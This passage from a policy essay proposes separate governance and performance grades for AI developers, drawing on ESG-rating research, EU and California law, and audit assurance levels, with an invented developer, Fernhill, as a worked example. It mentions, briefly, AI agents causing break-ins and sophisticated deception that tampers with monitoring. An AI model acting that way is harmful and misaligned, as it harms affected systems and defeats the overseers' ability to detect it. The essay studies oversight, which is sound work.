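Company boards also took the grades seriously, and some companies had apparently changed their practices to raise their scores. Directors told the researchers that the ratings influenced ISS's advice to shareholders on how to vote, and by some accounts this advice could sway up to 20% of the vote. But the connection between the ratings and the advice was weak, since a company would have needed about 28 more points out of 100 on CGQ to make ISS about 6 percentage points more likely to support a proposal. Gow later doubted that changing practices to raise scores was worthwhile, and he told the raters'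 clients, "Don't pay for this stuff" (quoted by Gwynne in *Rating the Raters of Corporate Governance*).

### Why six ESG raters disagree

Many raters now grade governance as one part of an ESG rating, alongside environmental matters, such as emissions, and social matters, such as how a company treats its workers. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six ESG raters, including MSCI, Sustainalytics and S&P Global, and found an average correlation of about 0.54 between two raters' scores. This is higher than the correlation between most pairs of governance ratings, but investors can still get very different answers depending on which rating they buy.

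The researchers sorted the raters' indicators into a common set of categories, so that they could trace the disagreement to three sources. Berg (2022), in *ESG Measurement and Impact*, defines them as follows:

- **Scope** is which attributes a rater includes.
- **Measurement** is how the rater measures each attribute.
- **Weight** is how the rater combines the results.

*The Divergence of ESG Ratings*, a summary by Wang (2022), attributes 56% of the disagreement among six ESG ratings to measurement, 38% to scope and only 6% to weight. The researchers call this "a fundamental disagreement about the underlying data", in a passage quoted in Cadwalader's *ESG Ratings*. Recalculating all six ratings with the same weights would therefore leave most of the disagreement in place.

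Weights could matter more in a rating with only a few parts, as they did for Meta's lead over Alibaba Cloud in the Future of Life Institute's index.

Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which a company that scores well with a rater in one category tends to score well with the same rater in the others. A rater's general opinion of a company seems to affect the scores it gives in each category. The same effect may link governance and performance grades from a single rater, including those in the Future of Life Institute's index.

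### Two raters and two firms

Suppose two raters grade two invented firms, Alder and Birch, out of 100. The first rater weights emissions and the board at 50% each. The second also covers staff safety, and weights emissions at 60% and the board and staff safety at 20% each.

| Category | First rater: Alder | First rater: Birch | Second rater: Alder | Second rater: Birch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 80 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
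| Board | 60 | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Staff safety | – | – | 40 | 65 |
| Overall | 70 | 60 | 50 | 59 |

Alder scores 10 points higher than the other firm with the first rater and 9 points lower with the second. The raters agree completely about the boards but disagree about emissions, because the first counts total tonnes, which favours Alder as the smaller firm, while the second counts tonnes per dollar of sales.

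Changing the first rating into the second one step at a time shows how much each source contributes.

| Step | Alder | Birch | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater's original scores | 70 | 60 | Alder by 10 |
| Use the second rater's emissions scores (measurement) | 55 | 65 | Birch by 10 |
| Add staff safety, with equal weights (scope) | 50 | 65 | Birch by 15 |
| Use the second rater's weights (weight) | 50 | 59 | Birch by 9 |

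The change in measurement moves the result 20 points in Birch's favour, and the change in scope moves it another 5. The new weights then move it 6 points back towards Alder, because they give more weight to emissions, on which the second rater scores the firms equally. Taking the steps in another order would change these amounts, so any such split depends partly on the method used.

SaferAI's and the Future of Life Institute's ratings of AI developers differ in scope, because only the institute looks beyond safety frameworks, and in weights, because only SaferAI uses fixed ones. They may also differ in measurement, since they rank Meta and Google DeepMind in opposite orders even on safety frameworks alone, though different weights or newer evidence could also explain that. Berg and colleagues calculated how much each of these three sources contributed to disagreement among ESG ratings, but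 nobody can do the same for these AI ratings because the institute's reviewers grade whole domains, not individual indicators.

Making every rater use the same method would remove much of the disagreement. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose this for ESG because it would lock in an imperfect measure, make it easier for companies to manipulate and discourage anyone from improving it. They also find that the scores, though noisy, contain some useful information, particularly about share returns. But a score can be related to a company's share price without measuring how much harm the company does.

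### The European rules for ESG raters

In the United States, industry bodies cited *Rating the Ratings* when they asked for more oversight of governance raters. The European Union later went further by regulating ESG ratings. Since 2 July 2026, ESG raters operating there have generally needed permission from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which can inspect and fine them. Mondaq's *ESG Ratings Regulation* notes that ESMA had not authorised any raters by that date, and existing raters had until 2 November to apply. According to Legal 500's *Horizon Scanner Finance November 2026*, others may now publish an ESG rating only if the rater has applied to ESMA or is on its register.

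Under the rules, raters choose their own method, but they must apply it consistently, review it at least once a year and be able to justify it. They must also publish an overview of their method and data, including the limitations of both. They give more detail to their users and the companies they grade, such as how they fill in missing data and whether a grade changed because the method did. ESMA may not interfere with the method or the grades, so raters can still disagree with each other. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, has adopted rules that take effect in June 2028 and don't prescribe a method either.

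A company gets at least two working days' notice before its first rating so that it can correct factual errors, but it can't negotiate the result.

To limit conflicts of interest, the European Union bars a rater from selling consulting, credit ratings or statutory audits. A separate company in the same group can still sell them, though ESMA can intervene if that creates a conflict. Analysts can't rate a company whose shares they own or negotiate fees with the companies they rate. They must wait nine months before taking a senior management job at a company they have rated.

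Non-profits that publish ratings free of charge are exempt. If the same rules covered AI raters, the ban on consulting would probably stop a commercial rater from helping a developer write its safety framework and then grading it. SaferAI, which did this with G42, could be exempt as a non-profit.

The provision on combined ratings is the closest to the two-grade proposal for AI. Raters should normally give separate environmental, social and governance ratings. They may offer a single ESG rating instead, but only if they publish the weight of each part and explain how they chose it. They must also give users of the combined rating the result for each part, in a form that allows comparison of the three. An investor who cares mostly about governance can then ignore the rater's weights.

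Separate grades don't help when raters measure the same thing differently, which was the largest source of disagreement in Berg and colleagues' study. The required details about data may help users find out why two raters differ, but not which is right. Users would need the raters' records of past predictions to judge that, as Daines and colleagues proposed. The European Union requires raters to explain whether and how their methods rest on scientific evidence, but not to disclose how well their earlier ratings predicted outcomes.

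## What a two-scale rating of AI developers would require

The European Union's rules for ESG raters call for separate grades but leave the method to each rater. Anyone grading AI developers on two scales would also need a method. The design described here combines the separate published grades of English housing, the NRC's rule that good results can't cancel a very bad one, and the outside records that CMS uses to check nursing homes. No regulator or rater has adopted this design.

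### The two scales

Each developer would get a governance grade from G1 (best) to G4 and a performance grade from P1 to P4. Each grade would be set by the worst of three items. The rater would publish the level of every item but never combine the two grades.

| Item | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance: decision rights | A safety body can block a release, and records show that the company obeys it | It can block a release but has never had to | It can only delay or advise | No such body |
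| Governance: independent audit | Covers the whole company, and an outsider chose the auditor | Covers the whole company, which chose the auditor | Covers one product | None |
| Governance: commitments kept | At least 95% of a random sample | 85–94% | 70–84% | Below 70% |
| Performance: standard tests | Severe failures in under 1% of runs | 1–5% | 5–20% | Over 20% |
| Performance: serious incidents per million agent-hours | Under 0.1 | 0.1–1 | 1–5 | Over 5 |
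| Performance: median days from harmful action to containment | 2 or fewer | 3–14 | 15–60 | Over 60 |

The thresholds are only illustrative, because nobody yet has the data to set real ones.

The rater picks the sample of commitments, since a company would offer the ones it had kept. For the standard tests, the rater runs each model in every setup the company uses and counts the worst result. If staff use an internal research model without filters, the rater tests it without filters.

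An incident counts as one event, no matter how many agents take part. An agent-hour counts as exposure only if the agent could reach systems outside the company. Any delay between containing an incident and telling the public counts under governance if the company has promised to disclose within a set time.

The rater states the quality of the evidence beside each grade, from "public documents only" to the highest of the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose. If the evidence can't support a grade, the rater enters "not rated" and gives the reason: too little data, no adequate search for incidents, or refused access. Unrated companies stay in the published table, so a developer can't escape notice as the six companies without frameworks did in SaferAI's ranking.

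Basing each grade on its worst item makes the grades less reliable. Suppose a company deserves level 1 on all three governance items, and the rater has a 20% chance of marking each one too low. The company then has a 49% chance of missing G1 (1 − 0.8³). Averaging the items would reduce the effect of such errors, but also the effect of real failures. Publishing all six items helps because readers can see when a single doubtful judgment decided the grade.

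### One developer, graded both ways

Fernhill is an invented developer. Its safety committee blocked a release, and the company obeyed. An outside auditor examined the whole company, but Fernhill chose the auditor. The auditor sampled 50 commitments from Fernhill's safety framework and found evidence that it had kept 48 of them.

In standard tests, Fernhill's worst-scoring model failed severely in 8 of 400 runs, or 2%. Fernhill's agents worked for 2 million hours with access to outside systems and caused three serious incidents, which took 20, 41 and 90 days to contain.

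| Item | Result | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rights | Blocked a release and was obeyed | 1 |
| Independent audit | Whole company, auditor chosen by Fernhill | 2 |
| Commitments kept | 96% | 1 |
| Standard tests | 2% severe failures | 2 |
| Incidents | 1.5 per million agent-hours | 3 |
| Detection and containment | Median of 41 days | 3 |

Fernhill gets G2 and P3. Its incident rate is uncertain, since three incidents in 2 million hours are compatible with a true rate from about 0.3 to 4.4 per million hours, which spans levels 2 and 3. Its slow containment would lead to a P3 at either level.

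Fernhill's six items average exactly 2. A company at level 2 on every item would have the same average, but its containment would take at most two weeks. A hospital or bank that saw only the average would have no reason to ask Fernhill why its agents' break-ins went on for weeks.

Suppose Fernhill stops searching its agents' records next year and reports no incidents. The incident item improves to level 1, and there are no containment times to measure. If nothing else changes, the remaining five items average 1.4, which rounds to the top grade. Under the two-scale design, Fernhill's performance is instead listed as "not rated: no adequate search". If its framework promised regular searches, its share of kept commitments also falls.

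Fernhill could also inflate its exposure. Running agents for another 10 million hours on trivial tasks would cut its incident rate from 1.5 to 0.25 per million hours, which is level 2. The rater would therefore need to define which tasks count and check the reported hours against the company's computing records.

Few developers, if any, could get a performance grade today, because outsiders lack good figures for exposure. A rater could start by publishing the standard test results and marking the rest of the scale "not rated".

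### How much access each grade needs

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which the table summarizes. They describe the cost estimates as loose and very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What an auditor can establish | What an auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests; glaring gaps in documentation | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems |
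| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the systems' inner workings; sampled logs; records of decisions and past incidents; staff interviews | Whether practice matches policy in the areas examined; selective reporting of tests | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3 (high) | Years; several million dollars a year | All models, relevant staff and internal messages about safety | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
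| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, including unannounced visits and checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The governance scale requires audits at AAL-2. At AAL-1, an auditor can read the organisation chart and ask key staff about reporting lines, but relies largely on the company's account of how it makes decisions. At AAL-2, the auditor can check whether the company obeys its safety committee by comparing release checklists and records of escalated concerns with the commitments in the company's framework.

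Rating performance requires a different level of access for each item. AAL-1 is enough to run standard tests on a released model. Counting incidents requires at least AAL-2, which includes information on past incidents and samples of logs. Even then, an auditor could miss an entire system that the company never mentioned, so a record with no incidents is convincing only at AAL-3.

Brundage and colleagues call one such mistake "portfolio blindness", which means judging a company by its most visible or best-behaved system. Auditors who examined only OpenAI's public products before the Hugging Face attack would have made this mistake. The researchers also warn of "configuration drift", which happens when a company keeps the same model but changes a filter or adds a tool, and which makes earlier results out of date.

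They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year, given some investment in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if major investment began soon. The first round of ratings should therefore use AAL-2 evidence and warn readers that a determined company could still hide incidents.

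Auditing the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index at AAL-2 would cost at least about $9 million per round. OpenAI could easily afford its share, but a small developer might not. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns more generally that an audit process too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps in the market.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to study models, computing hardware and governance together, because weak governance is a reason to distrust a company's other evidence. They also want research towards a composite picture of each company's risk. These parts of the proposal seem to conflict with having two grades, but auditors can read all the evidence together and still publish separate grades, as with security at nuclear plants.

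The proposal also lets companies fix problems before an auditor publishes its findings. That is good for safety, but a performance grade should still count the failures the auditor first found. Otherwise the grade would measure only how well companies prepare for publication.

### What current law supplies

California has gone further than the federal government. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach behind the state's 2025 law SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies ways to verify their claims. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, they must also publish transparency reports and send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

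The public evidence is mostly about governance, and companies can redact what they consider trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). Most of the performance evidence is not public. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but these reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to the statute's text on CounselStack. The state will instead publish anonymised totals in an annual report, with the first due on 1 January 2027.

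A rater could use those totals only as a rough check on the whole industry. If the state counted 40 incidents and developers had publicly disclosed 25, the rater would know that some incidents had not been disclosed, but not which developers had withheld them.

The law may also miss many relevant failures. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the threshold for "catastrophic risk" is fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Developers' summaries of internal risk therefore needn't cover a break-in like those of 2026 unless it could have led to harm on that scale.

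SB 53 might have supplied more information, but legislators removed its requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to address opposition, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

SB 813, one of two laws about auditors that California passed in September 2026, creates a voluntary status for "independent verification organisations", auditors who have shown the state that they can assess AI risks. The law does not require any developer to hire one (text in CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). These organisations must report each year on their methods and funding, but do not have to report what they find at any developer.

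SB 813's definition of an audit moved from performance towards governance. An earlier version of the bill defined an audit as a check on whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, reliability and security. The final version defines it as a check on the internal controls and processes needed to comply with state law.

The companion law, AB 1405, is more useful for the governance scale. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, every audit report under the law must state whether the company followed its own internal safety standards, which is almost exactly the "commitments kept" item. Auditors can't review their own earlier work, and from 2029 they must be on a state register, which should open in 2027. They must keep their reports for ten years, but the article mentions no duty to publish them.

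The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Companies agree to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the findings. The outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, so the accord could produce evidence of performance as well as governance. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no common auditor or testing method, and the reports go to the company's own board. The results could therefore be impossible to compare across companies, even if they all honour the accord.

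The table also includes the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 belong with SB 53, since Ziosi describes both states' frameworks as similar to California's.

| Rule | Governance evidence | Performance evidence | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety frameworks and transparency reports | Incident reports | Frameworks and transparency reports, with redactions; incidents only as anonymous totals |
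| RAISE Act and SB 315 | Probably similar to SB 53 | Probably similar to SB 53 | Probably only in part |
| SB 813 | None about developers | None | Does not apply |
| AB 1405 | Audits of controls, if a company chooses to have one | Little | Apparently not |
| EU AI Act | Documents the Commission demands | The Commission's own evaluations | Mostly confidential |
| White House accord | Audits and board oversight | Assessments of whether controls work | No |

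California may soon require more. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says that a November 2026 state report recommended that the state set baseline safety standards itself and make independent testing compulsory from training to deployment. Companies would have to report a critical incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed verifiers would have to give regulators unredacted findings. These measures would give regulators, but not the public, most of the evidence for both scales.

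None of it is binding yet. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January.

### Who should issue the grades

Politicians and auditors have argued mainly about whether outsiders should assess developers at all. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, told CBS News, "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework." More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 calling for standards for independent evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The article also cites a Carnegie survey in which about three-quarters of Californians wanted the government to require testing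 of advanced models. President Trump prefers "self-policing", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

These arguments are about audits, which can stay private. SB 813's approach to public judgments is more cautious, since the bill requires the state to declare that its criteria don't amount to an endorsement of any AI system. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft would have set both minimum and "advanced" safety standards. A public grade could have been built on those two levels.

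**A regulator** could compel evidence, apply the same thresholds to everyone and penalise companies that hide incidents. It could also come under political pressure to relax its oversight. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission cut its inspections in 2026 and the Federal Reserve relaxed its test for banks, both after complaints about the burden of supervision. A state regulator would need new powers, because California can't currently force a developer to be audited.

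**Licensed auditors** have the staff to do detailed work, but the company they assess usually pays them. SB 813 allows this as long as the fee is at market rates and doesn't depend on the result. That rule prevents the most obvious conflict of interest, but auditors may still hope to be hired again. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The November report suggests that California consider having officials assign auditors to companies. Brundage and colleagues would go further at AAL-3 and require someone other than the audited company to pay.

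The accord has none of these safeguards. Desai objects that it doesn't define who may act as an assessor or what independence means. Her firm, Schellman, sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications, but she is right that the accord lacks these definitions. An assessor could help design a company's controls and then approve them, much as SaferAI graded the framework it had helped G42 write.

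**A non-profit** can publish whatever it finds and could start without a new law. But it depends on the companies for access and sometimes for resources. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is within the estimated cost of a whole AAL-1 audit. METR also did the analysis with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Neither fact shows that METR's findings were wrong, but a rater that relied on free credits from OpenAI every year would find it hard to give the company a P4.

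**Insurers** lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they have good reason to be accurate. But they care only about losses they cover. An insurer whose policy pays at most $100 million loses the same amount from a $100 million accident as from a $10 billion catastrophe. Some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, so they may not assess those risks at all. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on those requests quickly.

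The closest commercial product to a two-scale rating comes from the American accountants' body AICPA and the insurance-linked AI Underwriting Company (AIUC). They now offer a SOC 2 examination, which covers a company's controls, together with AIUC-1 certification, which includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. This gives customers some evidence about both governance and performance. But a certificate doesn't distinguish an excellent company from one that barely qualifies, and companies that would fail don't have to apply.

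Dividing the work would probably be best. A regulator would set the thresholds, assign the auditors and publish the grades. Licensed auditors would collect the evidence, and a levy on all developers would pay for it. Non-profits would keep running their own tests on released models, so that outsiders could compare those results with the official ones. Someone would also have to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", with government approval of its standards and the power to withdraw accreditation.

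### Objections

**With so few developers, a rater would need a long time to show that governance grades predict incident rates.** With nine companies, the correlation between grades and later incident rates would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. Five years of data would give 45 pairs of grades and incident rates and lower the required correlation to about 0.29, but only if each year's results were independent, which they wouldn't be.

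Part of the performance scale would be easier to check, because each developer runs many models. A rater could test whether the models that fail more standard tests also cause more incidents per hour. Grading would also work in a small industry, because the rater would compare each company with fixed thresholds. CMS's inspection stars rank nursing homes against each other, which would work poorly with only nine companies.

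Early thresholds will still be partly guesswork. Ziosi describes a dilemma in which acting too soon can entrench ineffective policies but waiting can leave society exposed. A trial period like the one the NRC ran before changing its system would help.

**Grades give companies a reason to hide incidents.** A "Not rated" result removes the benefit of not looking for incidents, but it doesn't stop a company from hiding the ones it finds. AAL-2 auditors could miss long-running concealment, so the rating would also depend on insiders reporting it.

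SB 53 protects employees who report certain serious risks, and the November report would extend that protection to contractors and former employees. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 doesn't protect outside evaluators from retaliation. This omission is odd because they may be the first outsiders to see a problem. A regulator should also lower the governance grade of any company caught hiding an incident. England's housing regulator did something similar, though less clearly, when it included Basildon's silence in a consumer grade.

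Companies might refuse to give auditors access. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company does this without a good reason. A failing grade on the performance scale would deter refusal more than "not rated: access refused", but it would mix unknown performance with bad performance, as xAI's F in the Future of Life Institute's index does. It is better to give the failing grade on the governance scale, because the refusal is itself evidence of poor governance.

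Disclosing the details of a fault can help attackers, so the rater can publish the grade at once and hold back the details until the company has fixed the fault, as with banks' security flaws. SB 813 sensibly lets verifiers redact their own reports for security reasons, but requires them to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and to keep the full version for five years. The standard tests also need to stay partly secret, or developers will train their models to pass them.

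**Performance grades would go out of date quickly.** If testing takes four weeks and a developer releases a new model every eight, its latest model will be ungraded half the time unless testing starts before release. The rater would have to attach each performance result to a named model and set-up, and withdraw it when either changes. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. They would review governance only once or twice a year, so a new model would suspend Fernhill's P3 without affecting its G2.

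**No past record predicts a catastrophe.** This objection is correct, and a better formula wouldn't answer it. Fernhill's three incidents help somewhat in predicting the next break-in, but very little in predicting whether a future model might help someone start a pandemic. Dangerous-capability tests are more informative about that, but only for the dangers somebody thought to test.

The rater should therefore state beside every performance grade which kinds of failure it covers. Governments should also keep emergency powers separate from the grades. Under California's proposal, officials could halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and a P1 should not protect its developer from such an order. A P1 also should not lead to fewer inspections, because Davis-Besse received little scrutiny while its ratings were good.
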